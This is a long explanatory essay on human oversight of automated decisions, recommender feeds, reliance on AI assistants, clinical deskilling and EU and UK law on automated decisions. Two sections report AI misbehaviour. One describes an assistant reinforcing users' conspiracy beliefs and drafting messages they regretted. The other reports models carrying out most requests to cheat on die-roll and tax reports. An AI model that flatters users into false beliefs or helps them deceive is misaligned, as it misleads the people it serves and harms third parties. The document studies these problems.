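In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" for a technical system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when a technical system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

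One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and many early accounts blamed the accident on human error.

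Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A caseworker with 15 seconds for each file is in this position. Her approval makes the decision officially human, so if it is wrong, the agency can discipline her and keep using the program. Green similarly criticizes agencies and software suppliers that pass responsibility down to junior staff.

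Not every reviewer can use this defence, though. A caseworker who had an hour, the whole file and the authority to change the result, but approved it without reading the file, had control and neglected to use it. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions (power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions) that help to distinguish the two cases. The first caseworker lacked the knowledge, while the second lacked the intention to do the job properly.

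### Designs that make review better

An office can send its reviewers only the cases where they are most likely to help. Suppose the program can pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 300 of its 500 errors. If reviewers see only these and work as before, they fix 90 errors and add 14, leaving 424. They also have ten times as long for each case. If this lets them catch 60% of the 300 errors, they fix 180 and still add 14, leaving 334, compared with 540 when they checked everything.

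However, nobody reviews the other 9,000 cases, where 200 errors remain. Selective referral works only if the program assigns low confidence to the cases it is likely to get wrong. It misses errors when faulty data lead the program to assign high confidence to a wrong decision. Reviewing a random sample of the other cases would reveal some of these errors.

Selective referral has worked in medicine. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every X-ray. In a trial with about 80,000 women, software estimated the risk of cancer for half of the X-rays. Two radiologists then read the riskiest of these, and one read the rest. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that this reduced the reading workload by 44% and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the normal system. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled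 different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

Managers can also plant test errors. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a gun or knife to a harmless bag, then display a message saying it was a test. This keeps threats from becoming so rare that screeners miss them, and measures how many they catch. An office could do the same by mixing 100 files with known errors into its 10,000 cases. If reviewers caught 30 of them, *d* would be about 30%. The office could estimate *f* by adding test files with known correct results.

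Feedback from such tests may help people improve. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden errors in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 in the second, although practice alone could explain some of the improvement. Reviewers might learn to recognise the test files, so managers would have to make them realistic. Managers would also have to keep the files from affecting real claimants.

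Another design asks reviewers to record their own decision before they see the program's. As Mitchell and colleagues note, people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that interfaces that made people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked these interfaces least. Independent decisions also take as much staff time as having no program. Seeing the program's answer early is not always harmful, since the Danish recruiters who looked at the software's list first chose a more balanced set of candidates than those who ignored it.

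Someone should also look for patterns across cases, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. An analyst who notices, for example, that half of the overrides involve people with two employers can have the program fixed for everybody, whereas a reviewer who overrides one result corrects only that case.

### Being heard

So far, human review has been measured by how many errors it prevents, but people may also want a human to listen to them. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on oversight concentrates on whether the judge, doctor or caseworker uses the AI well. Ji thinks it is just as important whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and influence it. Both a perfectly accurate program and a careful reviewer who never speaks to the claimant could fail this test.

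People seem to value a hearing even when it cannot help them. In an experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990, students thought a decision about their work was fairer if they could comment on it, even when they knew it was too late to change the decision. Those who could comment before the decision thought it fairer still. This supports giving people a say, but it also means that an agency could use a hearing that cannot change the outcome to make people accept a bad decision.

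A genuine hearing can improve accuracy too, because it brings in facts that no database contains. In the South African example, the woman could show a reviewer her brother's letter about the funeral money. Hearings are expensive, but software that approves the straightforward claims could free staff to talk to the people whose claims it would refuse. This works only if the agency does not cut those staff first, as Michigan did.

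## Do people still make their own choices when algorithms advise and act for them?

A benefits claimant cannot choose the program that assesses her claim, but people do choose many other algorithms. They scroll through a feed, follow a satnav or ask an AI assistant what to write to their landlord, and they can usually ignore the result. Critics say people lose agency here too, but they may mean different things by this. A satnav steers drivers if it sends them past a restaurant that paid to be on the route. Drivers depend on it if they will not set off without it, and they have lost a skill if they can no longer find the way with a map.

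Each of these can happen without the others. Experiments suggest that feeds clearly affect how long people stay online and have a small effect on their political opinions. Serious problems with AI assistants occur in a small share of conversations. Studies of skill loss have had conflicting results.

### How a feed learns what to show

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person, and in what order. Social media platforms rank posts largely by engagement. In a simple version, the program predicts how likely a user is to like or comment on each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results. In this invented example, a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10:

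score = 1 × chance of a like + 10 × chance of a comment

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about immigration | 5% | 6% | 0.65 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.40 |
| News story about bus fares | 6% | 1% | 0.16 |

The angry post comes first even though the user is least likely to like it. If the company cut the weight of a comment to 2, the photo would score 0.24 and the angry post 0.17. The order therefore depends on a business decision as well as on the user's habits.

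Suppose the user comments on the angry post to say that it is wrong. The program records the comment, predicts more comments on similar posts and ranks them higher the next day. If the user never scrolls down to the story about bus fares, the program gets no data on whether they would have read it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a model of this kind of loop with controlled experiments. It finds that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together polarise audiences and move them towards more extreme material.

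Users also cannot see what the program shows other people, whereas newspaper readers know that their neighbours saw the same front page. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, warned that society could not correct a problem it had no way to observe. They built a browser plug-in to monitor what people saw online. Researchers have since used browser extensions to change people's feeds as well as record them.

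### One answer instead of a list

Someone who wants a hotel room in Lisbon can scroll through forty ranked offers on a travel site. The ranking influences the choice, but the user can still compare all forty. An AI assistant may name just one hotel and explain why. The user can ask for others, but has to think to ask. An AI agent also books the room, so the user may first learn of the choice from the confirmation email.

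The user sees fewer alternatives each time and has to say more in advance. A traveller with a bad knee might notice the stairs in a hotel's photos but forget to mention the knee to an agent. But a travel site mostly infers preferences from past clicks, while an assistant can act on the sentence "I can't manage stairs". A good agent might therefore do better than a ranked list at meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to human reasons. However, if hotels pay the agent's maker for bookings, the user has no list that would reveal a better offer.

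### Do feeds steer people?

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the others with the usual algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

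People with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and Instagram than people with the usual algorithm. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that participants with the usual algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%.

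However, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes after three months. Two related experiments on Facebook, one that removed reshared posts and one that showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, did not detectably change political attitudes either.

Facebook's owner, Meta, worked on these studies but had agreed not to restrict the findings. The project's academic leaders suggested that three months might be too short, or that people had too many other sources of information. A chronological feed is also a questionable standard for comparison because, as Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out, it doesn't penalize people who post constantly to get attention.

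An experiment on X offers another explanation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

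Switching on the algorithmic feed moved some opinions to the right. Among people who started with the chronological feed, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic one considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had a worse opinion of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties and hostility towards the other party did not change.

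Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and conservatives, and far fewer by news organisations. New users of the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a switch to a chronological feed. If the same had happened on Facebook before 2020, removing the algorithm for three months would have been too late to show its effect.

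This is plausible but not certain. Only about 1,200 people started with the chronological feed, and people who choose it may react differently from other users. The effects were also small, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the researchers reply that these changes took only seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

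Other researchers have changed how feeds rank posts to reduce partisan hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for about a week, which changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 election. One favoured posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over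 recent decades, so the change undid about two and a half years of growth. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, but reported somewhat worse experiences online. The rankings only worked on desktop computers, so a change to the phone apps might have had a larger effect.

These experiments give modest support to Zuboff's view that companies steer people. Companies can clearly influence how long people stay on their platforms. They can also shift some opinions, although X's users clicked "follow" themselves and could have ignored the activists. But users could not take account of posts that the algorithm had left out.

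### Depending on an assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI assistants affect people's control over their own lives. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of the four researchers worked there. To protect users' privacy, Claude models classified the conversations. On a test set, their classifications were nearly always within one severity level of human ratings.

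The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic growth above nature, or write a public comment in her name that misstates her view.

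A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

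The last column, which also includes conversations with moderate potential, covers roughly 720 conversations about false beliefs and 270 about actions. In some of them, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, then ended relationships or sent angry messages. Others regretted sending romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

These rates are low, but assistants have many users. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The risk also varies by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Actual harm is probably undercounted, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the assistant.

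The researchers also rated dependence, which they treated as a risk factor rather than a harm. In severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. Harm was more common in conversations where people relied on Claude more. This does not show that reliance caused the harm, because people in a crisis may both rely on Claude more and be easier to mislead.

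In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, people had become more willing to discuss personal problems with it, or something else was responsible. Users gave the conversations containing these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its assistant to please users in the short term could make the problem worse. When the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to judge answers in training, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour.

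### Losing the skill

The strongest evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

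*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this as an early warning. The study did not assign procedures at random and covered only the three months before and the three months after the change, so differences in patients or season might explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

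| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant lasting gain or loss in either group. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last stage (one did only 14), so the trial could have missed a modest change.

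Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People may pay less attention when they are used to having help, then recover once it is gone. Earlier research found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI marked the growths for them.

The results are also closer than they look. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth fell to an estimated 0.53 to 0.89 times their earlier level, and the Norwegian trial's range for experienced doctors was 0.76 to 1.12. A ratio of 0.8 is within both ranges and would mean a fall in the detection rate from about 28% to 24%. The comparison is rough because the studies counted slightly different growths.

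Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, though the study had only six doctors.

Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss matters more if the equipment might fail, or if people need the skill to notice when it is wrong. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found no more growths with AI than without it, so they would have no gain in detection to make up for even a small loss of skill.

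### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also change what people choose to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed people ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while claiming ten sixes earned 60.

When people reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. This fell to about 75% when they had to give a program an exact rule for each roll, and to about half when they picked example data to train it. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose complete accuracy. The researchers think this is because people feel less dishonest if they don't have to spell out how to cheat.

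In a further experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear increase when the instructions were for an AI. But across this task and another about declaring income for tax, people carried out 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while AI models carried out 60 to 95%. The researchers used older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions worked best at preventing cheating.

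In one sense, the people who turned the dial to profit had more control, because they got what they wanted with less effort. But most people would not have told the same lies themselves, and a human assistant who refuses gives the person asking a chance to reconsider. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where a group has to pool money to avoid a likely loss for everyone. The effect probably depends on the task and how people give their instructions.

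### What people expect

Many Americans think AI will reduce their agency. In July 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked US adults how AI was likely to affect 12 human capacities, including agency and analytical thinking, over the next ten years. People expected more harm than good for all 12. In the center's 2026 survey, nearly two-thirds said AI's advance was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking.

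These answers are forecasts, so they cannot show that people have already lost anything. Respondents may be repeating what they have read, or judging other people's habits rather than their own. Daily users in the 2026 survey were satisfied with AI's usefulness, and in January 2025 half of AI model users said that using the models had improved their ability to learn new things.

The center also asked about current behaviour, and found in May 2026 that 27% of adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI models, and that some would be unhappy to lose them. That is not enough to show harmful dependence, since people would also be unhappy to lose a car or a friend.

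### When help gives people more choice

Handing over a task is itself a choice, and people did it long before computers. They hired accountants, followed doctors' advice and let friends order for them in restaurants. Someone who spends less time on a tax return has more time for things they care about.

Disabled activists developed a strong version of this argument. The independent living movement, which grew up in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, held that independence means deciding how things are done, even if somebody else does them. A man who cannot dress himself is independent in this sense if he chooses his clothes and can dismiss his assistant. By the same reasoning, a blind woman who uses AI to read her post gains independence, because she no longer has to wait for a neighbour to read it or let the neighbour see her bank statements.

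People without access to experts may gain in a similar way. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might learn from an AI assistant that an eviction notice is invalid. The Norwegian trial gives this argument some support, since AI helped the less experienced doctors but not the others. But people without expert help are less able to spot bad advice. The tenant could lose her home if the assistant is wrong about the law, a mistake that a lawyer would be more likely to notice.

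### Would they choose it again?

A good test of whether delegation is welcome has two parts: people should endorse the result when they think it over, and they should be able to stop without undue hardship. The blind woman's delegation passes if she is glad of the help and could go back to asking her neighbour. Delegation fails the first part for the people who regretted the messages Claude had drafted, and the second for a doctor who is happy with AI but can no longer work without it.

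Endorsement has to be informed, because a person can sincerely endorse a false belief. Most users whose belief in conspiracy theories Claude had reinforced expressed no regret, and they rated those conversations more highly than average. It would be more revealing to ask whether they would still approve if they knew how Claude had reached its answer and what evidence it had ignored.

People also need more than an off switch to be able to stop using an algorithm. X's users could leave the algorithmic feed with a click, but they would still see posts from the accounts it had led them to follow. In the dishonesty experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, which would be easy because reporting a die roll takes no special skill.

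Researchers can test both parts by getting people to stop using a technology for a while. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Those who left became less politically polarised and somewhat happier, though they knew less about the news. When they were free to return, they used Facebook less than people who had never left, which suggests that some of their earlier use was a habit they did not endorse. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials of AI assistants. Such a trial could follow the same design by paying regular users to stop for a month, testing what they can still do alone, and counting how many go back.

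## Can the law put people back in control of automated decisions?

A driver whose account a program has blocked may need the law to get it back, while someone who dislikes a social media feed can leave it. The European Union bans computers from making many important decisions alone, and its highest court has interpreted the ban broadly. But enforcement is slow, and Uber was fined about €825 million for practices it says it stopped roughly four years earlier. Meanwhile, several governments are making it easier to adopt automated decisions.

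### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions about people since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from relying on automated processing alone when they assessed someone's behaviour.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, sets out when Article 22 applies. Suppose an online lender's program refuses everyone with a credit score below 600. The lender meets all the conditions:

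- It makes a decision about a person.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing, because no employee considers the application.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example.

Most online advertising falls outside Article 22 because its effects are too small, and ordinary feeds probably do too. But Article 22 can apply to programs that do not use AI. It would cover a fixed rule like South Africa's bank check if a European welfare office used the rule to refuse people benefits.

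Despite the ban, an organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The court held that national laws that authorise automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

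These exceptions could cover many decisions. A parliament can authorise its tax office to automate assessments, and a lender can argue that it needs instant decisions to offer online loans. In practice, Article 22 may affect how organisations automate decisions more than whether they do.

The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. If it were only a right to object, it would not protect borrowers who did not know that a program had refused them.

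### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but said that the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because banks chose whether to lend.

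If the court had accepted this argument, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

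According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, it was not obvious that a score could count as a decision, and the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved. This leaves a practical problem, because SCHUFA might not know how each bank uses its scores. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a low score, while another looks at their income and accepts 40% of them. The same score would probably be a decision only at the first bank.

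The ruling still closes a loophole that would have let a company avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another act on it.

### What an explanation must contain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but does not say how detailed it must be. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The phone company had refused a customer because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer's credit score was actually good.

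The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says that an explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. Saying how much different data would have changed the result may help. For example, a company could tell a customer that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it.

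A company that says the information contains a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Houston's teachers had no such right when the supplier of their ratings kept its method secret. That May, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, Rijo reports.

This meets part of Danaher's demand that citizens be able to examine and dispute the factors a system uses. It works best for a model with a few understandable factors. With a model like Togo's, which used hundreds of details of people's phone use, a company could truthfully give many different explanations of the same refusal and might pick the least embarrassing one.

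### Uber's blocked drivers

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber, which has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. It is the biggest such penalty so far. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States.

Uber's software suspended the accounts of drivers who showed signs of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The Dutch authority also found that the software suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if their ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told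 drivers enough about these decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. According to CNA, it told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and said it would appeal.

About 120,000 people drove for Uber in Europe at the time of an earlier set of violations, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, so the 126 who lost their accounts this way were roughly one driver in 950. That count covers only one year and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total. It based the fine on Uber's size rather than the drivers' losses. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*,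 puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%.

The case also shows how long it can take to get a remedy.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The period covered by the decision begins |
| 2020 | The French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complains on behalf of more than 170 drivers |
| April 2021 | The Dutch authority starts to investigate the drivers' complaint |
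| 2021–22 | Uber ends automated fraud suspensions, then deactivations based on ratings, by its own account |
| December 2023 | The authority fines Uber €10 million for not giving drivers enough information |
| July 2024 | It fines Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States |
| August 2026 | It fines Uber about €825 million for the automated decisions |

The decision came about six years after the complaint and up to eight years after the first drivers lost their accounts. The eight-year figure is less certain because Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, dates the events to between 2020 and 2022. By comparison, pupils in England got rid of their exam algorithm in four days by protesting.

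The delay may make the law look weaker than it was. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) gives two dates on which Uber says it stopped, both after the complaint. The company may have changed for other reasons, but if the complaint or the investigation persuaded it, future drivers benefited years before the fine.

Fines go to the state, so the drivers who lost income are still waiting for compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped drivers get their data from Uber, is preparing a class action to seek it. The drivers may wait longer if Uber's appeal takes years, as appeals against large fines often do.

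### Is a token human enough?

Uber would have had a better defence if an employee had approved each suspension. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so organisations have an incentive to add a person to the process, even if that person does little.

EU regulators' guidance says that human involvement must be meaningful, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee simply approves every score. The SCHUFA ruling goes further in one respect. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that it applies even if bank employees are involved, because they almost always followed the score. Even at a bank that employs real reviewers, the important decision may therefore happen before staff see the file.

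In another case against Uber, drivers in Britain and Portugal sued after the company permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that a team of specialists had reviewed the cases, and a court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the reviewers' role was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained their qualifications. The ruling casts some doubt on Uber's denial that it automated permanent deactivations, since having a reviewer does not prove that a person made the decision.

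The law requires more than a token human reviewer, but outsiders will often struggle to show that a reviewer is only a token. They would need the company's records of how long reviewers spend on each case, what they can see and how often they override the program. Override rates alone are weak evidence, and testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would be better. The Dutch data protection authority has consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention, which could clarify what a company has to show.

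California has tried to define the human role more precisely. Under its rules on automated decision-making, whose main duties apply from January 2027, a reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the program's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This covers two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, knowledge and power, but does not guarantee that the reviewer has enough time.

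Lawmakers can also avoid the problem by giving people the same rights whether a person or a computer made the decision. For decades, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit. This rule applies to decisions by employees as well as computers, so a lender can't avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the computer decides.

### How often do people use these rights?

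Nobody appears to have counted how many Europeans have asked for human intervention or contested an automated decision under Article 22. In a 2022 review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna found 19 court rulings on automated decisions and more than 50 regulators' decisions, opinions and guidance documents. That is very few for a law that had applied across the EU for four years. But a lender that privately reconsiders a refusal leaves no public record, so the true number of challenges must be higher.

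A person first has to find out that a program made the decision. Rijo writes that most people discover this by asking an organisation for the data it holds about them, which takes time and some knowledge of the law. They may then need help, as the Uber drivers had from a human rights group and a data specialist, and few borrowers would go to that much trouble over one loan.

Even a determined person may wait years. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018. The regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the EU court ruled more than five years after she first complained. The ruling did not end her case, because the EU court only interprets the law and sends the dispute back to the national court.

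People use their rights much more when doing so is easy. Many of the 165 million appeals against online platforms' moderation decisions took only a few clicks. Losing a post is usually much less serious than losing a job or a loan, so there are probably few known Article 22 cases more because the right is hard to use than because people lack interest.

### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

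The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, even if a person makes the final decision. But it does not cover simple programs that only follow rules written by people, so it might not cover an averaging formula like Robodebt's. Article 22 would still apply to a refusal by such a program.

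Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject a result and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum time per case, so an office could train its staff well and still give them 15 seconds per file. It also does not require anybody to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

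Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation if a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a recruiter rejected a jobseeker after seeing that the system had ranked her low, she could use this right. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, she would first have to show that the recruiter had not really made the decision.

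These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU made the change because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Duty or right | Original date | New date |
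|---|---|---|
| Oversight of AI in areas such as employment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | Apparently unchanged |

The right to an explanation seems to have applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But the EU did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, and it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right without them. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case has also moved to December 2027. Until then, some people may have a right to an explanation without anyone having to tell them that AI was involved.

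A company that put a type of system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, the law firm Cooley gives a deadline of 2 August 2030, the date the original Act set for systems that authorities were already using. A welfare office could therefore use an AI system for several more years before these duties apply, although the GDPR would still cover any decisions the system made alone.

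### Governments that are loosening the rules

The Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 itself so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would settle the meaning of "necessary" in companies' favour. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would no longer frame Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft from the member states seemed to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the member states agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026, but that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own.

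Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the ban in Article 22 from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most decisions that significantly affect people without human involvement, if they tell those people about the decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A British employer can therefore reject job applicants automatically without showing that this is necessary for a contract, as long as it provides these safeguards.

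The British law defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, which should rule out token reviewers. But it also lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard without passing a new act.

New Zealand's government introduced a bill in May 2026 that would let computers make any decision about welfare benefits, according to the Green Party (2026), which opposes it. Its spokesperson, Ricardo Menéndez March, argues that a computer cannot weigh the consequences of refusing someone help, and points to Robodebt as a warning. Calculating a payment from a person's age and rent is very different from judging whether they had a good reason for missing an appointment, but a bill this broad would cover both.

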